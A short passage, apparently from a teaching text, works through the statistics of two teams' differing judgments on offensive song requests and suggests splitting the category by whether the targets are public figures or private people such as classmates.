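The teams differ by 25 points on offensive requests, and chance is an unlikely explanation. With about 33 cases of each kind per team, and the same values of C, P and E as before, the standard error of the difference is about five points. So the company should read the cases. It might find that the first team wrote mostly about politicians and the second mostly about classmates and colleagues, who could be hurt by a cruel song even though nobody had listed them as victims. The company could then split the category and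 ask the public again, while adopting rules for the other two kinds of request.
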